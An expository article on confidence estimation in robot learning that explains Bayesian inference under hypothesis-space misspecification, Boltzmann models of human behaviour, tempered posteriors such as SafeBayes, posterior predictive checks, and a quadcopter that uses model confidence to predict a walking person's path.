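# Confidence estimation in robot learning: uncertainty among hypotheses and misspecification of the whole set

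## Doubt among hypotheses and doubt about the whole set

Confidence estimation in robot learning covers how a robot measures how far it can rely on what it has learned. Much of the work concerns robots that infer what a person wants from the person's demonstrations of a task or corrections while the robot works. Most of these robots choose from a fixed set of candidate answers that a designer wrote beforehand. The data may be insufficient to identify the right candidate, or the right answer may be missing from the set. Ordinary probability calculations measure doubt among the candidates but not doubt about the set as a whole.

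*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of a household robot arm that carries cups. A person wants the cup to stay close to the table, so she pushes the arm down. The designer gave the robot a list of things a person might care about, but it includes the table only as something to avoid hitting. The robot has to explain the push using only the hypotheses it has, all of which are wrong.

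What the person wants done is the objective, written as a cost to minimise or, with the sign reversed, a reward to maximise. Designers often build it from features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the speed of the arm or its distance from a laptop. In the set-up of Bobu and colleagues, the cost of a trajectory x (the whole path of the arm) is a weighted sum:

$$C_\theta(x) = \theta_1\Phi_1(x) + \theta_2\Phi_2(x) + \dots + \theta_d\Phi_d(x)$$

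Here Φ₁(x) is the total of feature 1 along the path, and θ₁ is its weight. Each list of weights θ is one hypothesis about what the person wants, and the hypothesis space is the set of lists the designer allows. If no feature measures distance to the table, no choice of weights can express the wish to stay near it.

A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty begins with a prior P(θ), the probability of each hypothesis before any data. The likelihood P(D | θ) is how probable the observed data D would be if θ were the person's objective. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the data are in:

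$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(D \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole hypothesis space, and dividing by it (normalising) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. It also removes information about how well the hypotheses explain the data in absolute terms. Suppose there are three hypotheses with equal priors, and the push has likelihoods of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05 under them. The posterior probabilities are about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. If the likelihoods were all a thousand times smaller, at 0.0006, 0.00015 and 0.00005, the posterior would be exactly the same. Only the denominator would differ, so a robot that keeps just the posterior cannot distinguish the two cases.

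The posterior ranks the hypotheses against each other but does not show whether they are all bad. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes belief in this framework as a fixed unit of mass, so the learner can give more to one hypothesis only by taking the same amount from others. It contrasts this with version space learning, a simplified counterpart that eliminates any hypothesis that makes a single mistake on the data. If the data are noise-free, this can eliminate every hypothesis, which shows that the original set was missing something. A posterior cannot give this sign because its total mass is fixed. A flat posterior is not an equivalent sign, since it arises whether the hypotheses explain the data equally well or equally badly. Further data can also concentrate the mass on one wrong hypothesis.

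### Learning an objective from behaviour

Everything above depends on the likelihood, and to compute it the robot needs a model of how people act on their objectives. Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for behaviour that gets a high reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, usually demonstrations, and searches for the reward or cost that would explain it.

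The simplest model is a person who always acts optimally. It is too strict for real demonstrations, because one clumsy movement would give the true objective a likelihood of zero. Bobu and colleagues, like many others in the field, use the Boltzmann model, named after a formula from physics, in which low-cost behaviour is more probable but nothing is ruled out:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}}$$

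The sum runs over all the trajectories x′ that the person could have chosen (an integral, when there is a continuum of them). The number β, which is zero or greater, sets how closely the choice follows the cost. If two trajectories differ in cost by one unit, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the lower-cost one at β = 1, and about 148 times as likely at β = 5. At β = 0 the costs have no effect and every trajectory is equally likely. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the trajectories of lowest cost, which means the person chooses perfectly.

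At β = 0, the robot models the person as acting at random. The likelihood is then also the same under every θ, so the data cancel out of Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior, and the robot learns nothing from her. Doubling every weight in θ while halving β leaves the formula unchanged, so values of β are comparable across hypotheses only if the designer fixes the overall size of θ. Bobu and colleagues, who state this condition, fix the length of θ at one.

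The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over trajectories with the hypothesis held fixed, while Bayes' rule divides by a sum over hypotheses with the data held fixed. A push can have a low Boltzmann probability under every hypothesis on the list, which is evidence that the list is inadequate, but the division in Bayes' rule removes that evidence.

### Misspecification and underspecification

The cup and the table are a case of misspecification because no hypothesis in the space is true or close enough to the truth. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, use a stricter definition, under which a model is misspecified whenever the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. They accept that this makes every model of the real world misspecified. That is correct but not much help to a robot, which would have to distrust every model. Bobu and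 colleagues address the narrower case in which the person's true cost function lies far outside anything the robot can represent. How far is too far depends on the task, and no formula determines it.

Underspecification is a different problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives an example in which a person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. She cares about the laptop on the table, but she can't attend to everything at once. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so her movements pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot's features include distance to the laptop this time, so the true objective is in the hypothesis space, but the demonstrations don't single it out.

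Merker and colleagues formalize this by giving each feature its own β. The behaviour then depends on each feature only through the product of its β and its weight, and a product near zero has two possible explanations. The person may be indifferent to the laptop (weight near zero), or she may not have been attending to it (β near zero). When β is near zero for a feature, every value of its weight gives the data the same likelihood.

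Ideally, underspecification produces a wide posterior. But a standard learner uses a single β for all features, so it takes the scatter around the laptop as evidence that the laptop does not matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, therefore treat the posterior on such features as misleading and discard it before asking the person anything further. The error in this case was in the model of the person, not in the list of objectives.

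That model is one of the designer's assumptions, and it can be misspecified too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models of human behaviour are well known to be misspecified in most applications. Its successor, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats ambiguity in the reward and misspecification of the behavioural model as separate problems, and states that neither is likely to be fully eliminated outside very narrow domains.

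The two kinds of doubt call for different remedies. Demonstrations in which the person attends to the laptop will settle the weight of the laptop feature, but if the robot has no feature for the table, somebody has to add one, however many times the person pushes the robot towards the table. Bobu and colleagues argue that starting with a much larger hypothesis space may not prevent this problem, because even a complex model is not guaranteed to cover everything a person may care about. They add that re-fitting the space to each new piece of human data risks overfitting to the latest one.

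### Four quantities called confidence

Papers on robot learning use "confidence" for at least four quantities, and a robot can score high on one and low on another.

The posterior probability of the best hypothesis is the most familiar confidence measure. It is 0.75 in both versions of the push worked out above, whether the hypotheses explain the push fairly well or hardly at all. It also depends on how the designer lists the hypotheses. If the designer splits the leading one into two nearly identical hypotheses that divide its prior between them, each gets about half its posterior probability, without any new information about the person.

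Other researchers measure the spread of the whole distribution. Shannon entropy, −Σ P(θ | D) log P(θ | D), is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. For neural networks, whose hypotheses nobody can list, engineers often train an ensemble of several networks on the same task and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. Kato and colleagues point out that the members usually belong to one class of model and so share one hypothesis space. If the truth lies outside that space, the members can all agree and be wrong.

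The difference between 0.6 and 0.0006 in the example reflects how well the best hypothesis fits the data. Bobu and colleagues measure this fit by having the robot estimate β together with θ instead of fixing β in advance, and they call the estimate situational confidence. A raw likelihood means little by itself because there are so many possible trajectories that any particular long one is improbable under every objective. Even a good fit does not imply that the objective is settled. In the laptop case, many different weights fit the demonstrations equally well.

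Finally there is the probability that the robot will succeed at its task. Here the work comes mostly from vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write C for the confidence a robot reports and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for success. The robot is calibrated if

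$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

so that of the trials on which it reports 80% confidence, it completes 80%. Not every score that tracks success is a probability in this sense. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, compute a raw score for how well successful demonstrations cover the current run, and then use runs with known outcomes, failures included, to convert that score into a probability that the run will eventually succeed.

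Calibration is a property of many trials, not of any single one. A robot that succeeds half the time and reports 50% on every trial is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for telling a good run from a bad one. Calibration also takes the definition of success as given. If success means that the cup reaches its destination unbroken, the arm in the opening example could report 95%, succeed 95% of the time, and carry the cup far above the table on every trip. It might also have a high posterior on one hypothesis and very little spread, in which case low fit would be the only one of the four quantities to indicate a problem.

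### Where misspecification falls between noise and ignorance

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the thing itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and, on the usual account, is the part that further information can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with heads and tails. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, and more information does not help. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it.

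By that definition, misspecification is epistemic, since the robot lacks knowledge that somebody could supply. To account for it, Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about which hypothesis in the space is best, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the best hypothesis in the space matches the truth. They acknowledge that most methods ignore model uncertainty by assuming that the space is correctly specified. Measuring it would require comparing whole hypothesis spaces, which they consider infeasible in practice. They think the problem mostly disappears for very flexible models such as deep neural networks. Kato and colleagues are less reassured, because a network's ability to represent the true function does not guarantee that training will find it.

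The standard calculation shows where the missing part goes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, and they start from the usual way of splitting the variance of a prediction ŷ for an input x:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid x, \theta]\big)$$

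The term on the left of the plus sign is the aleatoric estimate, the average noise that the hypotheses predict. The term on the right is the epistemic estimate, the disagreement between the hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses are straight lines and the data follow a curve. With enough data, all the plausible lines converge on a single line, and the epistemic estimate goes to zero. The gap between the line and the curve remains, but the model can only account for it as noise, so the method overstates the noise and understates the epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues add that flexible networks have the same problem, because limited data and regularisation (the penalties that keep a network from fitting every quirk of its training set) also leave systematic errors that the epistemic term omits.

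"Reducible" is also ambiguous. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a case with one hidden bit, 0 or 1, and two places to take measurements. At one place every reading is a coin flip unconnected with the bit, and at the other a single reading reveals it. A learner whose data all come from the uninformative place stays one full bit uncertain forever, though the uncertainty is plainly a lack of knowledge. Young concludes that whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from. This fits the laptop example well, since more demonstrations by someone who is not attending to the laptop will not help, but a question about it might. It does not apply to the table example, because Young's learner has both values of the bit in its hypothesis space from the start and lacks only the right observation.

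In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object to the two-way split altogether because researchers use the two terms for more than two distinct quantities. Misspecification seems a fair example, since it is epistemic by definition but largely absent from the epistemic estimate. In the Boltzmann model, a low β can similarly have different causes. A person who keeps pushing the arm towards the table is acting consistently and for a reason, but if her pushes are poor choices under every objective on the robot's list, the best-fitting β is low. β can also be low when a person's objective is on the list but she is clumsy.

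## What a belief does when the true hypothesis is missing

A coin example shows how a posterior behaves when the truth is not in the hypothesis space. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.6, and gives each a prior of one half, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.6 hypothesis by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = ½. After 20 tosses with 10 heads, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the posterior probability of that hypothesis is about 98%.

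So far the learner has little reason to doubt 0.6. If the chance of heads were 0.6, 20 tosses would give 12 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so 10 heads is only 0.9 standard deviations too few. For 400 tosses, the average would be 240 and the standard deviation 9.8, so 200 heads is about 4.1 standard deviations too few. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 experiments, but by then the learner's odds in favor of 0.6 are about 10³⁵ to 1.

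With half the tosses landing heads, the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the gap, in standard deviations, grows only with its square root. The gap reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for suspicion, at 96 tosses, when the odds are already about 280 million to one. The odds also grow quickly because 0.6 is being compared with 0.2, a very poor hypothesis, while the gap grows slowly because 0.6 is not very far from the truth. A robot that has felt only a few pushes from a person may well be in the position of the learner after 20 tosses.

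### Two hypotheses equally far from the truth

Now let the two hypotheses be 0.3 and 0.7, with the coin still fair. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the log odds follow a random walk, moving up or down by the same amount with equal chance. Their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses, and a small distance is enough for near certainty. Whenever there have been four more heads than tails, the posterior on 0.7 is about 97%.

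After 100 tosses, there is about a 76% chance that one of the two hypotheses has a posterior above 95%. After 1,000 tosses, the chance is about 92%. The two hypotheses are equally likely to be the favourite, and the favourite changes from time to time because a random walk of this kind keeps returning to zero.

After 100 tosses there will usually be about 50 heads, roughly four standard deviations from both the 30 and the 70 that the hypotheses predict. In this example, comparing the count with the predictions is enough to reject both hypotheses.

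Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, work through almost the same case, with hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8. They connect it to what the biologist Ziheng Yang called the fair balance paradox. Yang conjectured that the paradox explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees are overconfident. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes how these methods' confidence grows faster than their accuracy when the candidate trees are nearly equally wrong and there is a great deal of data.

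### Where the posterior gathers

The general rule behind both examples uses a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the data come from a distribution q, and a hypothesis θ assigns them the distribution p(y | θ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

$$D(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y \mid \theta)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a hypothesis from the true distribution is how much higher the log probability of an observation is under the true distribution than under the hypothesis, on average. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a fair coin, the divergence is about 0.020 for the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.6, 0.223 for 0.2, and 0.087 for both 0.3 and 0.7.

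After n independent observations, the log odds between two hypotheses equal the log prior odds plus a sum of n terms, one for each observation. By the law of large numbers, the average of those terms settles at its expected value under q, which is the difference between the two divergences. So, approximately,

$$\frac{P(\theta_1 \mid D)}{P(\theta_2 \mid D)} \approx \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}\; e^{\,n\,[D(q \| p_{\theta_2}) - D(q \| p_{\theta_1})]}$$

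For 0.6 against 0.2, the exponent is 0.203 per toss, so 20 tosses give the odds of 58 to 1 found above. The odds on the closer hypothesis grow exponentially if the divergences differ at all. If the divergences are equal, as with 0.3 and 0.7, the exponent is zero and the odds only fluctuate randomly. Because only the difference between the divergences matters, the odds can become enormous even when both divergences are large.

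For a finite list of hypotheses, this argument requires independent observations from one unchanging distribution, a prior above zero for every hypothesis, and finite divergences. An infinite divergence means the hypothesis rules out something that does happen, and a single such observation eliminates it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the classic treatment of spaces with infinitely many hypotheses. Under regularity conditions, the posterior ends up within a set Berk called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the model, on where the prior puts its probability and on the actual distribution of the data. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, restate the result in terms of divergence: the posterior gathers on the part of the prior's range where the Kullback-Leibler divergence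 is lowest.

If the model is correct, the set of closest hypotheses contains only the true value, and the posterior converges to it. If the model is wrong, the set may contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any one of them. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) later gave conditions for convergence to a single point that don't require the model to be correct. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that the posterior also gathers near the closest hypotheses in infinite-dimensional spaces, such as sets of arbitrary curves. The speed depends on the size of the space and on how much prior probability lies near those hypotheses.

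"Closest" here refers to log probability, averaged over everything the data might contain. The closest hypothesis in this sense can lead to a worse decision than another hypothesis would. Suppose the coin lands heads with chance 0.45, the hypotheses are again 0.2 and 0.6, and the learner must bet at even money on heads or tails. The divergence of 0.6 is 0.046 and that of 0.2 is 0.159, so the posterior concentrates on 0.6 and the learner bets on heads, losing an average of 10 cents per dollar. A learner that was certain of 0.2, a much worse description of the coin, would bet on tails and gain an average of 10 cents per dollar. Gelman and Shalizi note more generally that the hypotheses with the lowest divergence may give neither accurate values for the quantities of interest nor the best predictions.

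The robot arm that has no feature for the table has a similar problem. As pushes accumulate, its posterior concentrates on the weights that make them least improbable, but the lowest-cost trajectory under those weights may not carry the cup any closer to the table.

### A regression in which Bayes' rule goes astray

Grünwald and van Ommen found in tests on linear regression that a learner whose hypotheses are all wrong could take a very long time to find the best of them, though Berk's theorem might suggest that it will eventually do so.

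Their simplest experiment fits a curve to points (x, y). A fair coin decides how the computer generates each point. On heads, x is random between −1 and 1 and y is zero plus Gaussian noise. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The true curve is therefore the flat line y = 0. The hypotheses are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with Gaussian noise of the same variance everywhere. They include the flat line and a noise level that is right on average. The only error in the hypotheses is the constant variance, since half the points have no noise.

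With 100 points, ordinary Bayesian inference produced a curve that strayed far from the correct flat line. Inference did well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), even though those points lie exactly on that line. They call these points in-liers to distinguish their effect from the harm that outliers do.

The main experiments replaced the polynomials with up to 50 or 100 independent input variables, only four of which affected y. Half of the points again had all their values at zero, and Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. When the noise assumption was correct, Bayesian inference found the four variables, and raising the maximum from 50 to 100 made essentially no difference. When the assumption was wrong, the posterior moved to models with many irrelevant variables, and over the first 100 points the squared prediction error averaged about three times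 that of the best model. The posterior also implied smaller errors than those that occurred. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 variables than with 50.

The explanation is that Bayesian prediction averages over hypotheses, and the average can make predictions that no single hypothesis can. If a learner gives equal probability to 0.3 and 0.7, it predicts 0.5 for the next toss of the fair coin, which is right although both hypotheses are wrong. In the regression, no single hypothesis can have little noise at zero and more elsewhere, but an average over many complicated curves can come close to that. The average then has a better log score than the best single hypothesis, even though most of its curves are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It would be very improbable if the model and prior were correct, and in one run they put its probability under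 that assumption at less than e⁻³⁰.

The result is consistent with the theory of Bayesian prediction, which guarantees a good log score for the average prediction. That average can score well even when the hypotheses in it are poor, and a robot that acts on one objective, or on the average weights, uses the hypotheses rather than the average prediction.

How far the result generalises is less clear. In the published version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) acknowledge that experiments with finitely many variables and finite samples cannot prove that the posterior would stay wrong forever. In 2014 they had described the set-up as "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks if the easy points have a little noise. But they also cite later work by de Heide in which their repair clearly beat ordinary Bayesian inference on several real data sets.

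### Raising the likelihood to a power

The repair gives the data less weight. In place of the ordinary posterior, the learner uses

$$P_\eta(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}\, P(\theta)$$

where the exponent η, which Grünwald and van Ommen call the learning rate, lies between zero and one. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the posterior stays equal to the prior. In the first coin example, η = 0.4 reduces the odds after 20 tosses from 58 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and the learner needs 50 tosses to become as certain as it would otherwise have been after 20.

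The right exponent η depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. SafeBayes tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the points seen so far, and calculates the expected loss on the next point of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It then chooses the η with the lowest total loss. Scoring single hypotheses removes the advantage that the average gets from hypercompression. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion, which scores the average, but it tended to pick values close to 1 and failed to fix the problem.

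In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the flat line. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many points to reach the same accuracy as it did when the noise matched the model, which is about as good as one could hope for when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference in the main comparison and sometimes did better in other comparisons.

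A small η can also serve as a warning, since SafeBayes chooses a value well below one only if the ordinary posterior keeps spreading over hypotheses that disagree about the next observation. The coin with two equally bad hypotheses triggers this warning. The posterior is nearly certain at most moments, but it passes through an even split every time the random walk returns to zero, and the losses from those moments add up. With 0.2 and 0.6, however, there would probably be no warning. The posterior quickly settles on 0.6, the best hypothesis available, so lowering η would only delay this. SafeBayes helps a learner find the best hypothesis in its space but cannot detect when that hypothesis is not good enough. Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"*, say that it cannot handle some problems of misspecification.

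The exponent η resembles the β of the Boltzmann model, since both multiply the cost in an exponential and both leave the prior unchanged at zero. But they are not the same. Write Z(θ, β) for the sum over trajectories in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Starting from a model with β = 1, raising the likelihood to the power η gives the left-hand expression, while lowering β from 1 to η gives the right-hand one:

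$$\frac{e^{-\eta\, C_\theta(x)}}{Z(\theta, 1)^{\eta}} \qquad\qquad \frac{e^{-\eta\, C_\theta(x)}}{Z(\theta, \eta)}$$

The numerators are equal, but the normalising terms differ and depend on θ, so the two changes can lead to different conclusions about what a person wants.

Suppose a person can choose among three trajectories. Under objective A they cost 0, 1 and 10, and under objective B they all cost the same. She takes the one that costs 1 under A. At β = 1, her choice has probability 0.27 under A and 0.33 under B, so with equal priors B is ahead. Raising both likelihoods to the power 0.2 gives 0.77 and 0.80, which leaves B ahead by less. Lowering β to 0.2 instead gives 0.42 under A and 0.33 under B. This puts A ahead, because a less exact person who held objective A would often take the second-best trajectory but still tend to avoid the one that costs 10.

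With equal priors, raising the likelihood to a positive power cannot change which hypothesis is most probable; it only brings the posterior closer to the prior. Lowering β instead changes the model of the person, so each hypothesis makes new predictions. The right-hand expression is still a probability distribution over trajectories, while the left-hand one in general no longer sums to one. Grünwald and van Ommen point out the same difference in their regression, where η and the inverse of the noise variance are interchangeable in the exponent but not in the factor in front of it. Their results also give some reason for caution about estimating β with ordinary Bayesian methods. In one variant of their experiment, choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion amounted to estimating the noise variance, and that failed too.

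### Checking the fit in absolute terms

Since neither the posterior nor a tempered version of it measures how well the best hypothesis fits, statisticians have proposed doing that as a separate step. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), the statistician George Box splits a Bayesian model into two factors:

$$P(D, \theta) = P(\theta \mid D)\; P(D)$$

Box uses the posterior P(θ | D) to estimate θ and P(D) to criticize the model. P(D), the denominator of Bayes' rule, is the probability that the whole model, including the prior, gives to the data. Its raw size means little, so one has to compare it, or some summary of the data, with the values that would be typical if the model were true.

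Gelman and Shalizi recommend a variant, the posterior predictive check. The analyst draws a hypothesis from the posterior, simulates a data set from it of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. She then picks a statistic, any number computed from the data, and compares its real value with the simulated ones. The proportion of simulations whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real value is a p-value.

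For the coin with hypotheses 0.2 and 0.6, the natural T is the number of heads. After 20 tosses, about 26% of simulated data sets would have 10 heads or fewer, so a count of 10 is no cause for concern. After 400 tosses, only about 3 in 100,000 would have 200 or fewer. The check then rejects both hypotheses because neither could plausibly have produced the data, and it needs no third hypothesis for comparison. But it has the same delay as before. At 20 tosses, the posterior can be 98% and the check clean even though the space does not contain the truth, and no other test based on the same count would resolve this.

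In practice, Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs to p-values. One example is a model of American voting in which richer people lean Republican by the same amount in every state, while the states differ in their overall leaning. Plots of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. After letting the effect of income vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that any of the models was true.

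A check can only find the kind of misfit that its statistic measures. If the hypotheses included a 0.5 chance of heads and the tosses strictly alternated between heads and tails, the number of heads would fit perfectly, but the number of switches would be far too high. A passed check is therefore weak evidence unless it had a good chance of failing if the hypotheses were wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this property severity, and Gelman and Shalizi adopt the idea.

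### Objections to checking

Critics often complain that posterior predictive checks use the data twice, to fit the model and again to test it. Fitting pulls the simulations towards the real data, so the check is too lenient. An extreme case is a learner that allows every chance of heads from 0 to 1 for a coin. Its posterior centres close to the observed proportion of heads, whatever that is, so the real number of heads always falls near the middle of the simulated numbers and a check on that number can never fail.

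The complaint is correct about such cases, and Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a dispute over whether the checks have too little power to be useful. The analyst can avoid the problem by choosing a statistic that the fit does not adjust, such as the number of switches, or by testing the model on data held out from fitting. Box's version simulates from the prior and so uses the data only once, but a vague prior can then make almost any data look typical. Gelman and Shalizi add that the critics are also looking for better checks, so they already agree that being able to reject a model without naming an alternative is worthwhile.

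The deeper objection is that model checking falls outside Bayesian reasoning. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, argued that uncertainties can be combined only by the rules of probability, and that inference therefore rests on probability alone. On that view, a p-value gives no grounds for abandoning a model. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who holds that pure significance tests have no role in the Bayesian framework. Schervish says that someone willing to consider other models should add them to the hypothesis space and compute the posterior over the larger space.

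Box (1982) replied to this kind of view by arguing that science alternates between two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism. In his view, Bayes' rule completely solves estimation and can help compare models that someone has already written down. But its answers are conditional on the model, so it cannot do the most essential part of criticism, which needs a frequentist justification. Gelman and Shalizi agree and are willing to call such checks of the model non-Bayesian. In their experience, there are always further specifications that nobody had thought of. They also do not think that adding a catch-all hypothesis is a small correction, because someone has to specify how probable the data would be if none of the listed hypotheses were true, and that choice can change the posterior substantially.

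Box's side of this argument is stronger for a robot. Schervish's advice depends on being able to extend the hypothesis space when something seems wrong, which a robot with a fixed list of features cannot do while a person is pushing its arm. But the philosophy behind the checks is less settled than the practice. One commentator in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman considers this philosophy underdeveloped.

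Checking also leaves open how much misfit is too much. With enough data, a check will reject any model that is not exactly true, and Gelman and Shalizi are already sure that their own models are not exactly true. After 40,000 tosses of a fair coin, the hypothesis that it lands heads with probability 0.51 would be off by about four standard deviations, but it would still be very good for most purposes. They therefore advise choosing statistics that are sensitive to the errors that would undermine the particular conclusion being drawn. That is harder for the robot arm than for a pollster. The height of the cup above the table would be an excellent statistic, but a designer who had thought of it would probably have already made it a feature. The robot needs a statistic that can detect a misfit even when nobody has guessed the cause, such as how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best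 behaviour under the best available hypothesis.

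## A quadcopter predicting where a person will walk

When a person is walking across a room, a robot can measure this shortfall as extra distance. If she is heading for the door, the best path is a straight line, and any detour adds distance. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used this measure to decide how far a small quadcopter should rely on its predictions. The quadcopter has to fly to a destination in the same room without hitting her. It has to predict where she will be, but does not have to learn an objective from her.

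The quadcopter's model predicts that a person will walk to a known goal by the most direct route. In the main example, the quadcopter has no information about a coffee spill on the floor. The person steps around the spill on her way to that goal, so her path differs from the predicted one.

The model gives every step u that she could take from position x a value, where g is the position of the goal:

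$$Q(x,u) = -\lVert u\rVert - \lVert x+u-g\rVert$$

This is the negative of the sum of the step's length and the distance that would remain after it. If the goal is 4 metres straight ahead, a one-metre step towards it has the value −4, and a one-metre step directly to the side has the value −5.12, because 4.12 metres remain. The Boltzmann model then uses Q in place of minus the cost to give each single step a probability P(u | x, β).

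Researchers traditionally called β the rationality coefficient, because a low β describes a person who seems to ignore her own goal. But a person can seem to ignore her goal while acting rationally, as when she walks around spilled coffee. Fisac and colleagues kept the formula but proposed that β measures how well the robot's model explains the person's motion, so they call it model confidence. Bobu and colleagues later used β in the same way for objectives and called it situational confidence.

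### Updating the belief about β

The robot considers about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and keeps a probability b(β) for each. After every step it applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{P(u_t \mid x_t, \beta)\; b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u_t \mid x_t, \beta')\; b_t(\beta')}$$

Suppose the person is choosing between two steps whose values differ by 1, which corresponds to a metre of extra distance. The chance that she takes the worse step is about 0.00005 at β = 10 and 0.475 at β = 0.1, so taking it shifts the odds towards β = 0.1 by a factor of about 10,500. The chance that she takes the better step is almost 1 at β = 10 and 0.525 at β = 0.1, so taking it shifts the odds towards β = 10 by a factor of only 1.9, and it would take 15 better steps to offset one worse step.

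Bayes' rule still normalises the probabilities over the listed values of β, so the belief about β is also only a comparison between hypotheses. It can reveal a bad model because the list includes values near zero, at which all steps are almost equally likely. A high probability on those values means the model predicts the person's steps hardly better than chance. A low β thus serves as a catch-all hypothesis with a definite likelihood, that of random steps.

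After a long series of good steps, the odds on a high β would be so large that even the factor of 10,500 from a bad step would not reverse them. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore move the belief slightly towards an even spread, so that old evidence fades. If the robot redistributed 1% of the probability evenly over ten values each time, no value could start the next update below 0.1%. The odds of β = 10 against β = 0.1 could then never exceed about 1,000 to 1, and a single bad step would put β = 0.1 ahead by about ten to one.

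The same method works when the person may be heading for any of several known places. The robot keeps a joint belief over the goal and β, and if no goal explains her steps well, the probability moves to low β for all of them. A joint belief is practical only for a short list of possibilities. For other quantities, such as her walking speed, the robot keeps a single running estimate and infers β as if that estimate were correct. A fall in β can indicate when re-estimating those quantities would be most useful.

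### From predictions to a flight path

The robot predicts her position by applying the Boltzmann formula to every possible step from where she is now, then to every possible step after that, and so on, weighting each β by its current probability. A high β gives a narrow band of likely positions leading to the goal, while a low β spreads them in all directions. In the example with two steps, if the robot began with even odds between β = 10 and β = 0.1, it would give the worse step a probability of 24%. After seeing her take that step once, it would raise the probability to 47.5%.

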